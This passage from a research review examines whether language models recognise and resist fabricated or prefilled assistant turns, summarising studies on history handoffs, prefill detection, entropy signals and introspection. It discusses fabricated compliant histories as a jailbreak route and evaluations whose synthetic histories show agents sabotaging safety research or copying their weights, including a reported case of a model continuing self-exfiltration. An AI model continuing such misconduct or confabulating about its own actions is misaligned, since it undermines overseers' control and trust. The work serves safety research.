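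The complete set of combinations makes it possible to separate the quality of the text from whether it is the model's own. Let q be how useful a model's text is as context, and let o be any extra benefit a model gets from text it wrote itself. If model A writes the earlier replies and model B the last one, the change from B's baseline is

Δ(A→B) = q_A − q_B − o.

Each model's quality, q, is added as often as it is subtracted across the 72 differences, so it cancels out and the average change equals −o. The published differences average +2.0 points on Multi-IF and +0.4 on CoQA. On average, then, a model's own replies were no more useful to it than another model's, and may have been slightly less useful.

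This calculation assumes that a given text is equally useful to every model. Khraishi and colleagues do not report the average or its uncertainty. Nearly all of the 2 points come from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did better after every other model's replies than after their own. Khraishi and colleagues note that the Multi-IF score partly reflects how well the first model met the early constraints, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the second model behaved differently.

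DeepSeek V3.2 is the best candidate for a model that benefits from its own text. On CoQA it scored lower after any other model's replies than after its own. This was true even of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored higher than DeepSeek when each continued its own conversation. But DeepSeek showed no such loss on Multi-IF. Across the nine models, the amount a model gained or lost from other models' text on one test had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the amount on the other. The correlation should have been higher if models generally discounted text they had not written.

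The CoQA passage stayed in the context, so the second model could always have checked it. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models sometimes stayed consistent with the earlier answers instead. This matters more for persistence than the average score does, because it means a model can treat another model's answers as settled.

### How good the earlier text is

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*) compared 17 models on three versions of long Chinese conversations. In the first, each model continued a conversation containing its own earlier replies. In the second, the earlier replies were by GPT-5.5. In the third, the model received only the user messages from the second version. The scores below are averages out of 100.

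| Task | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a detail mentioned in passing | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Keep track of values that change | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Withhold an action until its conditions are met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

On the memory tasks, GPT-5.5's replies often restated the important detail. For example, if the user mentioned owning a cat, a reply might turn this into an explicit rule about which plants were safe. On the tasks with changing values, scores were no better with GPT-5.5's replies than with none. Other models scored lower with their own replies, which sometimes repeated outdated values or contained partial plans that conflicted with later updates.

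GPT-5.5 serves as a control because it wrote the fixed replies itself, in a separate run. Its scores with those replies were within 2 points of its scores with newly generated ones on all three tasks. For the other 16 models, changing the author also changed the quality of the replies, since GPT-5.5 was the strongest model on the full benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on the memory tasks with its own replies, 78.6, but fell to 66.3 with GPT-5.5's. This drop is consistent with an effect of quality, but it could also reflect style or authorship.

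The experiment used one run and one judge. Ye and colleagues say that GPT-5.5 also wrote the user messages in the fixed history, so the first column may differ from the others in more than the replies. They report an average gain of 13.9 points from GPT-5.5's history, but the average across the three rows is 7.5.

The effects can be much larger when agents inherit a whole record of work. In *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), one model did the first part of a series of related tasks and another took over. The history included the first model's reasoning and actions, and that model's purchases or plans stayed in effect. The scores below are the percentage of remaining purchases that the second model got right in online shopping, where each series required six compatible purchases within a budget.

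| Model taking over | Source of the history | Own history | Inherited history | Change | Change with earlier successes matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-27B | 12.9 | 47.5 | +34.6 | +23.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-4B | 62.1 | 28.7 | −33.4 | −14.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B | 62.1 | 60.0 | −2.1 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B | 65.8 | 65.3 | −0.5 | +1.7 |

For the last column, Choi and colleagues kept only cases in which the same earlier purchases had succeeded and failed in the inherited history and in the model's own. Prior success explains part of the effect, since the loss for the larger Qwen model shrinks from 33.4 to 14.5 points in these cases. But matched histories can still differ, because two failures can involve different wrong products and leave different amounts of money. The matched subset also covers only 45 of the 150 task series for the two Qwen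 models, so it may not represent the rest.

Whether a model gained or lost from inheriting another model's history depended on which of the two was better at the task. In travel planning, where Qwen3.5-27B is much better than Gemma, Qwen lost 22.1 points with Gemma's history and Gemma gained 14.4 with Qwen's. The two models are about equally good at shopping, and neither lost much with the other's shopping history. If authorship were the main cause, both should have lost a good deal there.

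The coding study *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) removes one of the remaining differences by keeping the inherited work constant. One model started repairing a program and another finished. The second model always received the files as the first had left them, but the researchers either kept or removed the record of how the first model had worked.

Removing a weaker model's record raised the share of repairs that succeeded from 69.2% to 72.4% when Claude Opus 4.7 took over from Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 67.5% to 79.7% when GPT-5.6 Sol took over from GPT-5.6 Luna. Removing a stronger model's record lowered the share from 65.6% to 60.9% for Haiku and from 81.0% to 75.4% for Luna. If another model's text generally lowered success, removing it would have helped in both directions. However, Ganz and colleagues did not remove a model's record of its own work, so a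 smaller effect of authorship could still exist.

A model occasionally performs better after a weaker model's history than after its own. On a set of physics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 44.9% after its own history and 52.7% after Qwen3.5-4B's. DeepSeek sometimes reasoned until it hit the output limit, but this happened less often after Qwen's history. The gain was 19.1 points where DeepSeek's own history contained such a cut-off and 1.7 where it did not. Choi and colleagues used only 20 series of physics problems, but the result suggests that a model's own text can keep a failure going and that another model's text can interrupt it.

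### Habits that pass from one model to another

Choi and colleagues also measured how the models worked. For a given habit, they calculated how far the model taking over moved from its own average towards that of the model whose history it received:

shift = (value with inherited history − own value) / (source's value − own value).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model fully matched the source.

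With their own histories, Qwen3.5-4B used about 3.8 words per product search and Qwen3.5-27B used about 8.2. When each inherited the other's history, the smaller model shifted by 0.94 and the larger model shifted by 0.85 in the opposite direction. The larger model also mentioned checking its work less often, almost as rarely as the smaller model, which suggests that an inherited history can weaken a good habit by leaving it out.

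The results for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma are the clearest evidence that models can adopt the habits of text they did not write without getting noticeably better or worse at the task. When each model was given the other's shopping histories, its search length moved almost 90% of the way to the other's, while its success rate changed by about 2 points or less.

Errors can carry over in the same way. Huang and colleagues describe a user who asked for code for one data analysis method and later for another. With its earlier reply in the context, the model copied a setting from it that was wrong for the new method, but without that reply it wrote correct code.

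Much of the benefit of a stronger model's history seems to come from the record of how that model worked. When Choi and colleagues removed Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning before passing its shopping history to the smaller model, the smaller model's score fell from 47.5% to 17.3%. With a summary in place of the full record, the smaller model scored 10.7%, slightly below its score with its own history, even though the larger model's purchases were still in place. The reasoning may have supplied useful facts as well as an example to follow, so losing the example may not explain the whole drop.

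Imitation easily explains these changes, because the history contains examples of every habit the researchers measured. A model might also infer that the speaker is a careless shopper and act like one. The transfer tests described earlier could help distinguish the two explanations.

### From ordinary tasks to forbidden requests

These studies make it plausible that a fabricated compliant reply could sustain rule-breaking as well as a genuine one with similar content. Models readily continue habits and answers from elsewhere, and their own text has no consistent advantage. Whether a model can recognise its own text is a separate question, since it could recognise it and still continue other text in the same way.

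The size of these effects doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. A shopping agent will write a search query whatever its history contains, so the history only influences which query it writes. When a model receives a forbidden request, the history has to overcome training that favours refusal.

Suppose, for illustration, that a history multiplies the odds of a forbidden answer by the same factor as the odds of a correct purchase. For the smaller Qwen model, whose rate of correct purchases rose from 12.9% to 47.5%, the odds rose by a factor of about 6.1. A model that answers a forbidden request 1% of the time would then answer it only about 6% of the time. Refusal training could also change the factor, and there is no way to estimate by how much from the ordinary tasks.

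A stronger model's text usually improves the answer in an ordinary task, but in a jailbroken conversation it may contain more harmful detail, which could draw out more harmful detail later. Another model's reply might then be more effective than the model's own because it is more detailed, regardless of who wrote it.

The task most like a refusal is the one in *Hy-MultiTurn* that requires a model to withhold an action. In one example, the user asks for a plan to quarantine a batch of medicine before any of the agreed conditions for doing so has been met, and the model should record the facts without writing the plan. The history hardly affected the average score, but individual models varied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.4 with its own replies in the history, 55.6 with GPT-5.5's and 67.3 with none. With 35 tasks and a single run, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

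The researchers also did not design these conversations to include an earlier lapse that could persist. They could adapt the task by adding an earlier reply that contains an unauthorised plan. The model itself would write this reply in some conversations, and another model would write it in others. They would then ask for a second plan whose conditions have also not been met.

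## Whether models recognise and resist inserted turns

A fabricated turn might sustain rule-breaking less well than a genuine one if the model detects the insertion. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* is the most thorough test of whether models do this, and it measures detection and resistance separately. Detection means that the model, when asked, reports that part of its earlier text was inserted. Resistance means that its reply departs from the direction set by the inserted text.

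### A test with harmless preferences

A model's refusal to continue a history in which the assistant has begun to explain a fraud can't alone show that the model recognised it did not write that history, because safety training teaches models to refuse such requests whoever wrote the earlier turns. The researchers therefore asked about tastes, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They asked each model 1,527 questions, each in seven wordings, and kept a question only if the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 652 of the questions consistently.

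They then inserted text arguing for one of the two options, in one of three places:

- **Reasoning.** The model receives the start of a passage of reasoning, cut off mid-sentence, and has to continue it. For closed models that don't accept text in their hidden reasoning, the passage goes in the visible reply.
- **Opening of the answer.** The model receives the first 25 words or so of its reply, also cut off mid-sentence. This is an ordinary prefill.
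- **Past turn.** The history contains a complete fabricated reply, after which the user asks for one final answer. This is the closest of the three to a fabricated jailbreak history.

Inserted text can argue for the model's usual choice (same-direction) or against it (opposite-direction). If a model detects inserted text only by noticing that the opinion differs from its own, it should detect opposite-direction text and miss same-direction text. The inserted text in the main experiment counts as fabricated even though the tested model wrote it, on instructions to argue for the chosen option.

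GPT-5 judged whether each reply's final position was inconsistent with the inserted text, and counted hedging as resistance. The researchers then asked the model being tested whether any of its earlier text had come from somebody else, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They asked the same question about unaltered text to measure false positives.

Eight models accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences: three Claude 4.5 models, two Gemini Flash models and three open-weight models. Later Claude models reject prefills, so the full experiment could not be run on them, though a researcher could still repeat the past-turn part.

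### Detection without resistance

Opus 4.5 detected 34% of opposing insertions in its reasoning, 35% at the opening of its answer and 9% in a past turn. It never disowned its own text. The table divides its replies to opposing text by both outcomes. The second and last columns come from subtracting the published figures, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

| Where the text was inserted | Detected and resisted | Detected but complied | Resisted without detecting | Neither |
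|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 23% | 11% | 25% | 41% |
| Opening of the answer | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Past turn | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

The last two rows probably differ because of where the inserted text sits. A prefill leaves the model in the middle of a sentence that already takes a side, and the easiest way to finish it is to agree. A past turn is easier to contradict. In one case, a fabricated turn praised manicured lawns. Opus accepted the turn as its own but switched to its usual choice, a wildflower garden, explaining that its first answer had leaned towards what people conventionally value.

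The researchers found almost no correlation (0.08) between detection and resistance, but they calculated it from average rates across models, directions and kinds of insertion. Opus's individual replies show a stronger connection. After a past turn, Opus resisted about 55% of the time when it detected the insertion and 31% when it didn't.

Resistance may have caused some of the detection, so that connection doesn't show that noticing an insertion causes resistance. The detection question came after the reply, and a model that has just contradicted its earlier turn can use the contradiction as evidence of tampering. When the researchers let Opus explain its verdicts, half of its explanations for detected past turns cited such a contradiction.

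### Preference and style

All eight models resisted inserted text more often when it opposed their usual answer than when it agreed, with odds ratios from 6.5 to 32.4. The highest, for Opus 4.5, is large enough to raise a resistance rate from 1.5% to 33%. But much of the effect follows from the scoring. A model that ignored the inserted text and always gave its usual answer would count as resisting every opposing text and none of the agreeing ones. The effect shows how strongly models return to their usual answers, and it is little evidence of whether authorship affects their response.

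A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers brought back questions that Opus had answered less consistently across the seven wordings. Opus resisted more often when its original preference was more consistent, so an inserted opinion had more influence where the model's own opinion was weaker. Its detection rate stayed about the same.

To test the effect of style, the researchers had other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It had no effect on Gemini 3 Flash, whose detection depended more on direction. The other four models almost never detected inserted text. Rephrasing had small and inconsistent effects on resistance, and the pooled effect was close to zero once the researchers controlled for direction.

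Detection fell when the inserted text more closely resembled Opus's ordinary replies, from 34% to 6% for reasoning and to zero for both openings and past turns. Resistance also fell, though by less, so style may have a small effect on resistance too.

Models that seemed unable to detect insertions sometimes detected them when the style was strange enough. Gemma 3 27B detected only 1% of texts in shouted capitals but 96% of texts in a cutesy internet dialect. DeepSeek V3 detected fewer than 8% of texts in that dialect.

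### Suspicion that arrives late

Rephrasing a turn, which comes close to changing its author while keeping its content, made the Claude models much more likely to disown the text but did not consistently make them less likely to follow it. This counts against the version of character inference in which a model gives less weight to turns that look inserted. Either the models don't discount such turns, or they don't identify them as possibly inserted until asked.

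Warning Opus at the start of the conversation that some of its text might not be its own raised its resistance to opposing text by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the text was. Its detection of inserted text rose by 24 to 28 points. So a model that does not normally discount inserted text can do so when warned.

This resembles the test proposed earlier, in which a notice changes a turn's apparent author but not its text. But the warning also told the model not to let inserted content steer it, so Opus may have just been following an instruction. A false warning about genuine past turns raised apparent resistance from 1% to 12%, a much smaller change than after fabricated turns. This result is harder to interpret, because a genuine turn usually states the model's own preference, so a model that disregarded the turn would still tend to give the same answer. A genuine reply to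 a jailbreak would make a better test, because a model that disregarded it should go back to refusing.

Both accounts can explain why Opus returned to its usual answer after about a third of opposing past turns, and neither requires it to have recognised those turns as foreign. If it was imitating, the pattern in the text competed with habits from training, and stronger habits prevailed more often. If it was inferring character, one stated fondness for lawns was weak evidence against a character that training had already fixed.

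Cases where a model detected an inserted turn but did not resist it are easier to explain by imitation, since the model continued text that it later identified as not its own. However, these cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of them involved a prefill, which the model had to continue, and it classified the text only afterwards.

### When the inserted view is objectionable

The researchers repeated the experiment with 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking and willingness to deceive. Opus's resistance to opposing reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting inserted text fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inserted texts the model disowns and the share of genuine texts it claims as its own, so guessing gives 50%.

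The researchers also examined 493 of Opus's replies that resisted the inserted view and found that essentially none disowned the inserted text. Opus sometimes objected that the question seemed designed to draw out a damaging admission. In other cases it blamed itself. For example, after a fabricated turn condemned waking a niece for school, Opus reversed the verdict and said its first response had been absurdly overthought.

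*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports a similar reluctance to suspect tampering. When models with an injected belief about the user's request encountered a discrepancy, they attributed it to the user changing their mind rather than to somebody altering the model.

These results show that a model can reject an objectionable turn while still treating it as its own. A model that refuses a harmful request after a fabricated jailbreak may therefore regard the earlier compliance as its own mistake. However, the high-stakes questions ask only for opinions, and a model might respond differently to a turn in which it appears to have given forbidden help.

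### Continuing misconduct that somebody else began

Misalignment-continuation evaluations use inserted turns to test whether a model will continue serious misconduct. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* describes one that uses 500 synthetic histories in which an AI agent does something such as sabotaging research or copying model weights without permission. The researchers cut each history off partway through the misconduct, presented the agent's messages as the tested model's own, and asked for one more response. Another model judged whether that response continued the misconduct and whether it admitted the earlier actions were wrong.

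| Model | Did not continue the misconduct | Admitted the earlier misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 92% | about 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 76% | about 17% |

GPT-5.2 stopped the misconduct most often, in about 94% of cases, while the much older Claude 3 Haiku stopped in only about 58%. Opus 4.5 admitted the misconduct most often, in about 48% of cases, while most models did so in fewer than 10%. Models often stop misconduct without admitting it.

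The researchers did not measure how often the models would have started the misconduct themselves. If Sonnet 4.5 would almost never have started it, the inserted history had a substantial effect, because the model continued the misconduct in roughly a quarter of cases. If the scenario encourages misconduct even without the inserted history, the history may have contributed less.

When asked whether it had generated the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the fabricated histories. The researchers had no genuine examples for comparison because they could not easily get the models to produce the kind of misconduct these histories contained. A model that denies all serious misconduct would therefore also score well. If Opus disowned 88% of its own misconduct too, its balanced accuracy would be exactly 50%, which is chance level.

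The researchers suggest that the newer models may behave better because they are more inclined to return to good conduct, or because they are better at recognising misconduct, inserted text or an evaluation. A model that stops only because it recognises the insertion could look safer in the test than it would be after starting the misconduct itself. The researchers also note Anthropic's earlier finding that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself out of its developer's control once it believed it had begun one.

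Kirk and colleagues later developed a similar set-up in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), according to the same researchers. Any evaluation like this needs a way to tell whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the inserted turn.

### Claiming good work and noticing stray tags

Tests with harmless histories can include a proper control, because a model can produce such histories itself. The researchers collected 17,835 transcripts of software repair, other agent tasks and everyday chat, and asked models whether they had written the assistant's side. Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on software repair but only 52% on chat, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on software repair and 74% on chat.

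The wording of the question also made a large difference. Describing how insertion works and what signs to look for raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on software repair from 54% to 86%. Opus 4.5's accuracy was 80% with the basic question but 52% when it was asked to reason first. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, the researchers likewise told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50% chance of a prefill and suggested signs to look for. Tests of this kind measure what a model can notice when told to look, which may be much more than it notices in an ordinary conversation.

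Some of the success came from cues that had little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, said it remembered the whole thinking process.

In other transcripts, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the text. Removing them changed its attribution rate on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. An experimenter comparing genuine and fabricated jailbreak histories could easily introduce a similar formatting difference by accident.

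### Spotting the turn that doesn't fit

Models also produce different transcripts, which makes their scores hard to compare. The researchers therefore gave 14 models the same 198 conversations from public datasets. They left one assistant turn unchanged in some copies and replaced it in others, usually with a turn by another model. Each tested model rated from 0 to 100 how likely that turn was to have come from a different source than the other assistant turns.

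The researchers scored these ratings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen replacement receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen original, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.80.

A score of 0.80 is less useful for judging single turns. If the ratings for originals and replacements followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of originals would catch about 46% of replacements. Suppose 1 in 100 turns were a replacement. Only about 4% of the flagged turns would then be real replacements:

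0.01 × 0.46 / (0.01 × 0.46 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.04.

A model with this ability would have little reason to raise the alarm in ordinary use.

The tested models had not written the original conversations, so the experiment measures whether they can spot a turn that doesn't fit the surrounding turns, not whether they recognise their own writing. The results varied little with the model that wrote the replacement, which also suggests that the tested models were responding to a general mismatch.

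Some older models did worse than chance. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.34, so it tended to find the originals more suspicious. The replacements may have seemed more like proper assistant replies, since at least some of the originals were short and casual.

When the researchers asked only for the conversation to continue, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned it. In one example, which the researchers say they picked for effect, the assistant boasted of committing fraud in the inserted turn. Opus 4.5 refused to continue and said that it would not have said such things. It would probably have refused anyway, so the remark doesn't show that recognising the insertion caused the refusal.

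Another example suggests that a model can recognise a turn as foreign and still imitate it. In a conversation about crime statistics, the inserted reply was much more formal and structured than the rest. When asked about the reply, Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance that it had been inserted at 85% and pointed to the change in style. But it wrote in the same formal, structured style when asked only to continue the conversation. Sonnet 4 often writes that way, so a single case isn't enough to establish that the inserted turn was responsible.

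### Altered reasoning and newer models

In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues also informally tested whether DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b notice changes to their chains of thought. According to the summary in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the models rarely flagged edits, but were more likely to notice those that contradicted their instructions or affected their decisions. A careful reader could spot such a contradiction without knowing who wrote the text, much as Opus cited contradictions in the preference tests.

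Napa and colleagues followed up with four open models: gpt-oss-120b again, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a version of Qwen3. They altered half of the reasoning passages and told the models that an alteration was possible. Accuracy was generally only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's work on the same problem. Without the warning, accuracy was at chance.

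The models detected changes to their own reasoning no better than changes to another model's. They seem to have looked for text that was odd in general, and they did best when the oddity was obvious. When they were told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. They found a paraphrased or missing step in only a few per cent of cases.

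These results concern reasoning, which is often repetitive and disjointed even when nobody has edited it, so they may understate how well models notice edits to finished replies. Napa and colleagues also could not test the leading closed models, whose interfaces don't allow this kind of editing.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind STAR, tested 25 open-weight models, some of them much newer. It placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message and asked the model who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with probability 0.77 when the text was in an assistant message and at most 0.07 otherwise. Seven models made this distinction reliably in the main test, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in a version where the text answered a user's request.

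The models need not have generated any of this text, so a correct answer here means that they followed the role marker. A model that passes this test should tend to claim a fabricated turn as its own, unless something in the content reveals that it was inserted.

The label also affected some models' behaviour. In a number-guessing game, the writer of one message claimed to have set the number. Several models acted as the setter more often when that message carried the assistant's label, even though nobody asked them who had written it. A fabricated turn can therefore give a model a role in the conversation, at least in a harmless game. Li and colleagues did not test whether this also happens with a role that involves breaking rules.

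### What a refusal to continue shows

In the preference experiment, Opus 4.5 detected 9% of opposing past turns overall and about 15% of those it resisted (5 out of 33). This is a rough guide, but it suggests that resistance is only weak evidence of detection. If a model refuses a harmful request after a fabricated history of compliance, the refusal is probably even weaker evidence, because Opus resisted far more often on the high-stakes questions without becoming better at detection.

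Stable preferences are harder to separate from a reaction to harmful content, because a model's aversion to harm is itself a stable preference learned in training. The practical difference is whether the model would have refused in a fresh conversation. If a fabricated compliant turn lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 70%, it has weakened the model's resistance, even though the model still refuses most of the time.

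Recognition is a plausible explanation for resistance if the model refuses more often after fabricated turns than after genuine ones with the same content, and the difference is largest for the turns it can identify as inserted. The experiment proposed earlier could test this by asking the model whether it wrote the earlier turn, in a separate copy of each conversation and before it has answered the final request. The question then couldn't make the model suspicious when it answers the request, and a refusal couldn't give it a reason to deny writing the earlier turn.

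## Internal signs that a model is reading its own text

A model can't respond differently to two histories that are identical token for token. But most fabricated turns differ from what the model would have written, and its activations can reveal the difference. Activations are lists of numbers that the model computes at every token and uses to predict the next one. Attention lets later computations use activations from earlier in the text, so they can compare the token that actually appeared with the tokens the model had predicted.

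Activations can also encode plans for text further ahead. If a user asks the model to think of a food, its activations over that request may already represent pizza before it has written anything. An inserted reply about haggis conflicts with that plan.

The network computes the same predictions from the user's message regardless of who supplied the reply, so the comparison measures only how well the reply fits them.

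### Entropy and surprise

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before the next token arrives, and surprise measures how unlikely the token was once it has arrived:

H = −Σ p ln p, and S = −ln p(token).

Both are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Suppose the model gives "tea" a probability of 90% and "coffee" 10%. The entropy is

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.33 nats.

The surprise is 0.11 nats if the word is "tea" and 2.30 nats if it is "coffee". The entropy would be 0.69 nats if the two words were equally likely.

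If the model samples its next word from these probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy, 0.33 nats. If another writer chose each word half the time, the average surprise would be 1.20 nats. Foreign text therefore tends to have a higher average surprise than the model's entropy. One way to test whether the model reacts to this difference is to check whether its later predictions become less certain.

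### Most certain after its own text

*From Simulation to Enaction*, published in May 2026, reports a test of five models of 27 to 72 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families. Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and then read all five sets of answers in the assistant's position. For each set, the researchers averaged the entropy of the model's predictions, which is lower when the model is more certain. All five models had their lowest entropy on their own answers. If one model's answers had simply been easier to predict, the other four models should have had their lowest entropy on those answers instead.

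The advantage grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A difference of 0.1 nats is equivalent to having about 10% more equally likely options after another model's text, and 0.4 nats to having about 50% more. The researchers tested only two or three models in each size class, and those models differed in training as well as size.

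The paper's abstract reports a much larger effect, with entropy three to four times lower on on-policy text across model families and sizes. Authorship alone can't explain this, because the smallest models showed almost no advantage for their own text. Some of the paper's comparisons change the kind of text and the format as well as the author. For example, Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text without chat formatting. The cross-model test is better evidence about authorship because it keeps the questions and format the same.

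Llama also read the five sets of answers as user messages and as plain text without role markers. Its own answers had the lowest entropy in every format, but the gap was largest in the assistant's position. The base version of Llama read the same texts and did not respond differently to those the chat version had written.

To find out when the difference appears, the researchers tested successive versions of OLMo 3 32B. The base model again showed no advantage for its own text. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example replies, it showed one only in the assistant's position. Elsewhere it was less certain after its own text than after other models' text. The next stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. This extended the advantage to all three formats. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers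 then increased the advantage.

The fine-tuning and preference stages used text the model hadn't written, so a model can acquire this response without training on its own output. The researchers suggest that training on assistant replies makes the model more confident in the assistant's position, which leads to less surprising text, which makes the model more confident still. They did not test this explanation.

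The character a model writes in also affects the result. The researchers told all five models to answer as a pirate and then as a scientist, and each model still had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Llama's entropy was higher when it wrote as one character and read as another than when the two matched, and it was lowest when Llama both wrote and read as the ordinary assistant. A reply that breaks the rules is out of character for the ordinary assistant, so entropy may drop less on a genuine jailbroken reply than on a genuine recipe. This is an inference, because the experiment used only harmless questions.

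In a test closer to a fabricated history, the researchers gave Llama multi-turn conversations in which the assistant turns were either its own or written by Qwen2.5 3B, and examined how its activations varied with entropy and surprise. The patterns for the two kinds of conversation lay in nearly unrelated directions, although the model and format were the same. Llama's internal state therefore depended on whether the earlier turns were its own. However, the smaller Qwen model's turns may also have been worse, so a strong foreign model would make a better comparison.

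### Changing the surprise

The researchers next tested whether surprise causes the change in entropy. They took a fixed text, added a single token from a chosen place in the model's ranking of likely next tokens, and measured the entropy before (H) and after (H′). The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β.

The fraction on the right, (S − H)/H, is how far the surprise S exceeds its expected value H, as a proportion of H. In the earlier example it is about −0.7 for "tea" and +6.1 for "coffee". If a were 0.1 and β were zero, "tea" would lower the entropy by 7% and "coffee" would raise it by 61%.

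The sensitivity a was similar for chat text, web text and the base model. The constant β was near zero outside the chat format but strongly negative within it, so in a chat even a token exactly as surprising as expected made the model more certain. The chat measurements all came from the start of a reply, where the first token may determine much of what follows, so some of the drop in uncertainty may come from the position rather than from the chat format in general.

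Adding a token changes both the text and how surprising it is. To separate these effects, the researchers altered Llama's activations directly. They identified the activation patterns that accompany surprising and unsurprising tokens, then pushed the activations towards one or the other. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. The activations also contained a readable record of the entropy, but altering that record changed the output by only 0.04 nats in chat text. So a quantity that researchers can read from the activations doesn't necessarily affect what the model does.

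This mechanism explains how a turn the model didn't write can disrupt it even if the model never identifies the turn as foreign. It may account for only part of the own-text advantage, and the researchers leave open how the model recognizes its own text. The model could be responding to style, to the assistant's character or to a conflict with its plans.

### Haggis, and what the model reports

The researchers examined plans with pairs of requests. One request left the topic open ("Think of a food"), and the other fixed it ("Describe haggis"). Llama wrote an answer to the specific request, and the researchers prefilled the reply to each request with the first few words of that answer. The prefill was Llama's own writing in both cases, but it was on-policy only under the request about haggis.

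In all eight subject areas, from food to philosophers, Llama's entropy was higher when the prefill followed the open request. The base model's entropy was lower in that case, presumably because it had not settled on a topic and the prefill narrowed the possibilities. The result supports the decision to count a model's own words as fabricated when someone moves them to a different context.

Llama can also report that someone supplied its opening words (a prefill), at least when the instructions raise the possibility. To see what this report depends on, the researchers replaced the stored activations for the user's message with those for a paired message. When the inserted opening was about haggis, for example, they used the activations for a request to describe haggis. Llama then stopped reporting a prefill. In the five subject areas where it had reliably detected prefills, the probability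 of reporting one fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth.

The reverse also worked. When Llama had freely chosen a topic and the researchers replaced the activations with those for a different one, it falsely reported a prefill. This happened in all eight subject areas, though the researchers counted an area as a success if the replacement worked at any of several moments.

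The replacement worked even when it was made after Llama had finished its answer, just before it began to assess that answer. Llama therefore seems to make this comparison only when it has to report on its text. The researchers also split the replacement's effect into a part that involved the activations for surprise and entropy and a part that did not. The first part did not change the verdict, and the second reproduced the whole effect. A model can therefore become less certain after foreign text through one mechanism and report that the text is foreign through another. This may help explain why, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, even the best detectors hardly ever mentioned a replaced turn until asked.

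### A word the model did not mean to say

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) had earlier found that Claude models also use their previous activations when they judge whether a reply was theirs. Anthropic announced the results in late October 2025, and the paper appeared on arXiv in January 2026. Lindsey works at Anthropic and co-wrote *From Simulation to Enaction* with one other researcher.

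Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then inserted a random word as the model's answer. In one example, the sentence was about a crooked painting and the inserted answer was "bread". In the next user message, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that, and Claude Opus 4.1 said it had been an accident. Lindsey calls the inserted word a prefill, but the word is already a complete past turn when the model responds to this question.

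Lindsey then repeated the conversation while adding an activation pattern for bread to the model's processing of the sentence. To obtain the pattern, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when a user asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words. The text of the conversation did not change, but Opus 4.1 now accepted "bread" as its intended answer. According to Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), the model also made up a reason, claiming it had been thinking of a short story in which the word came after the line about the painting.

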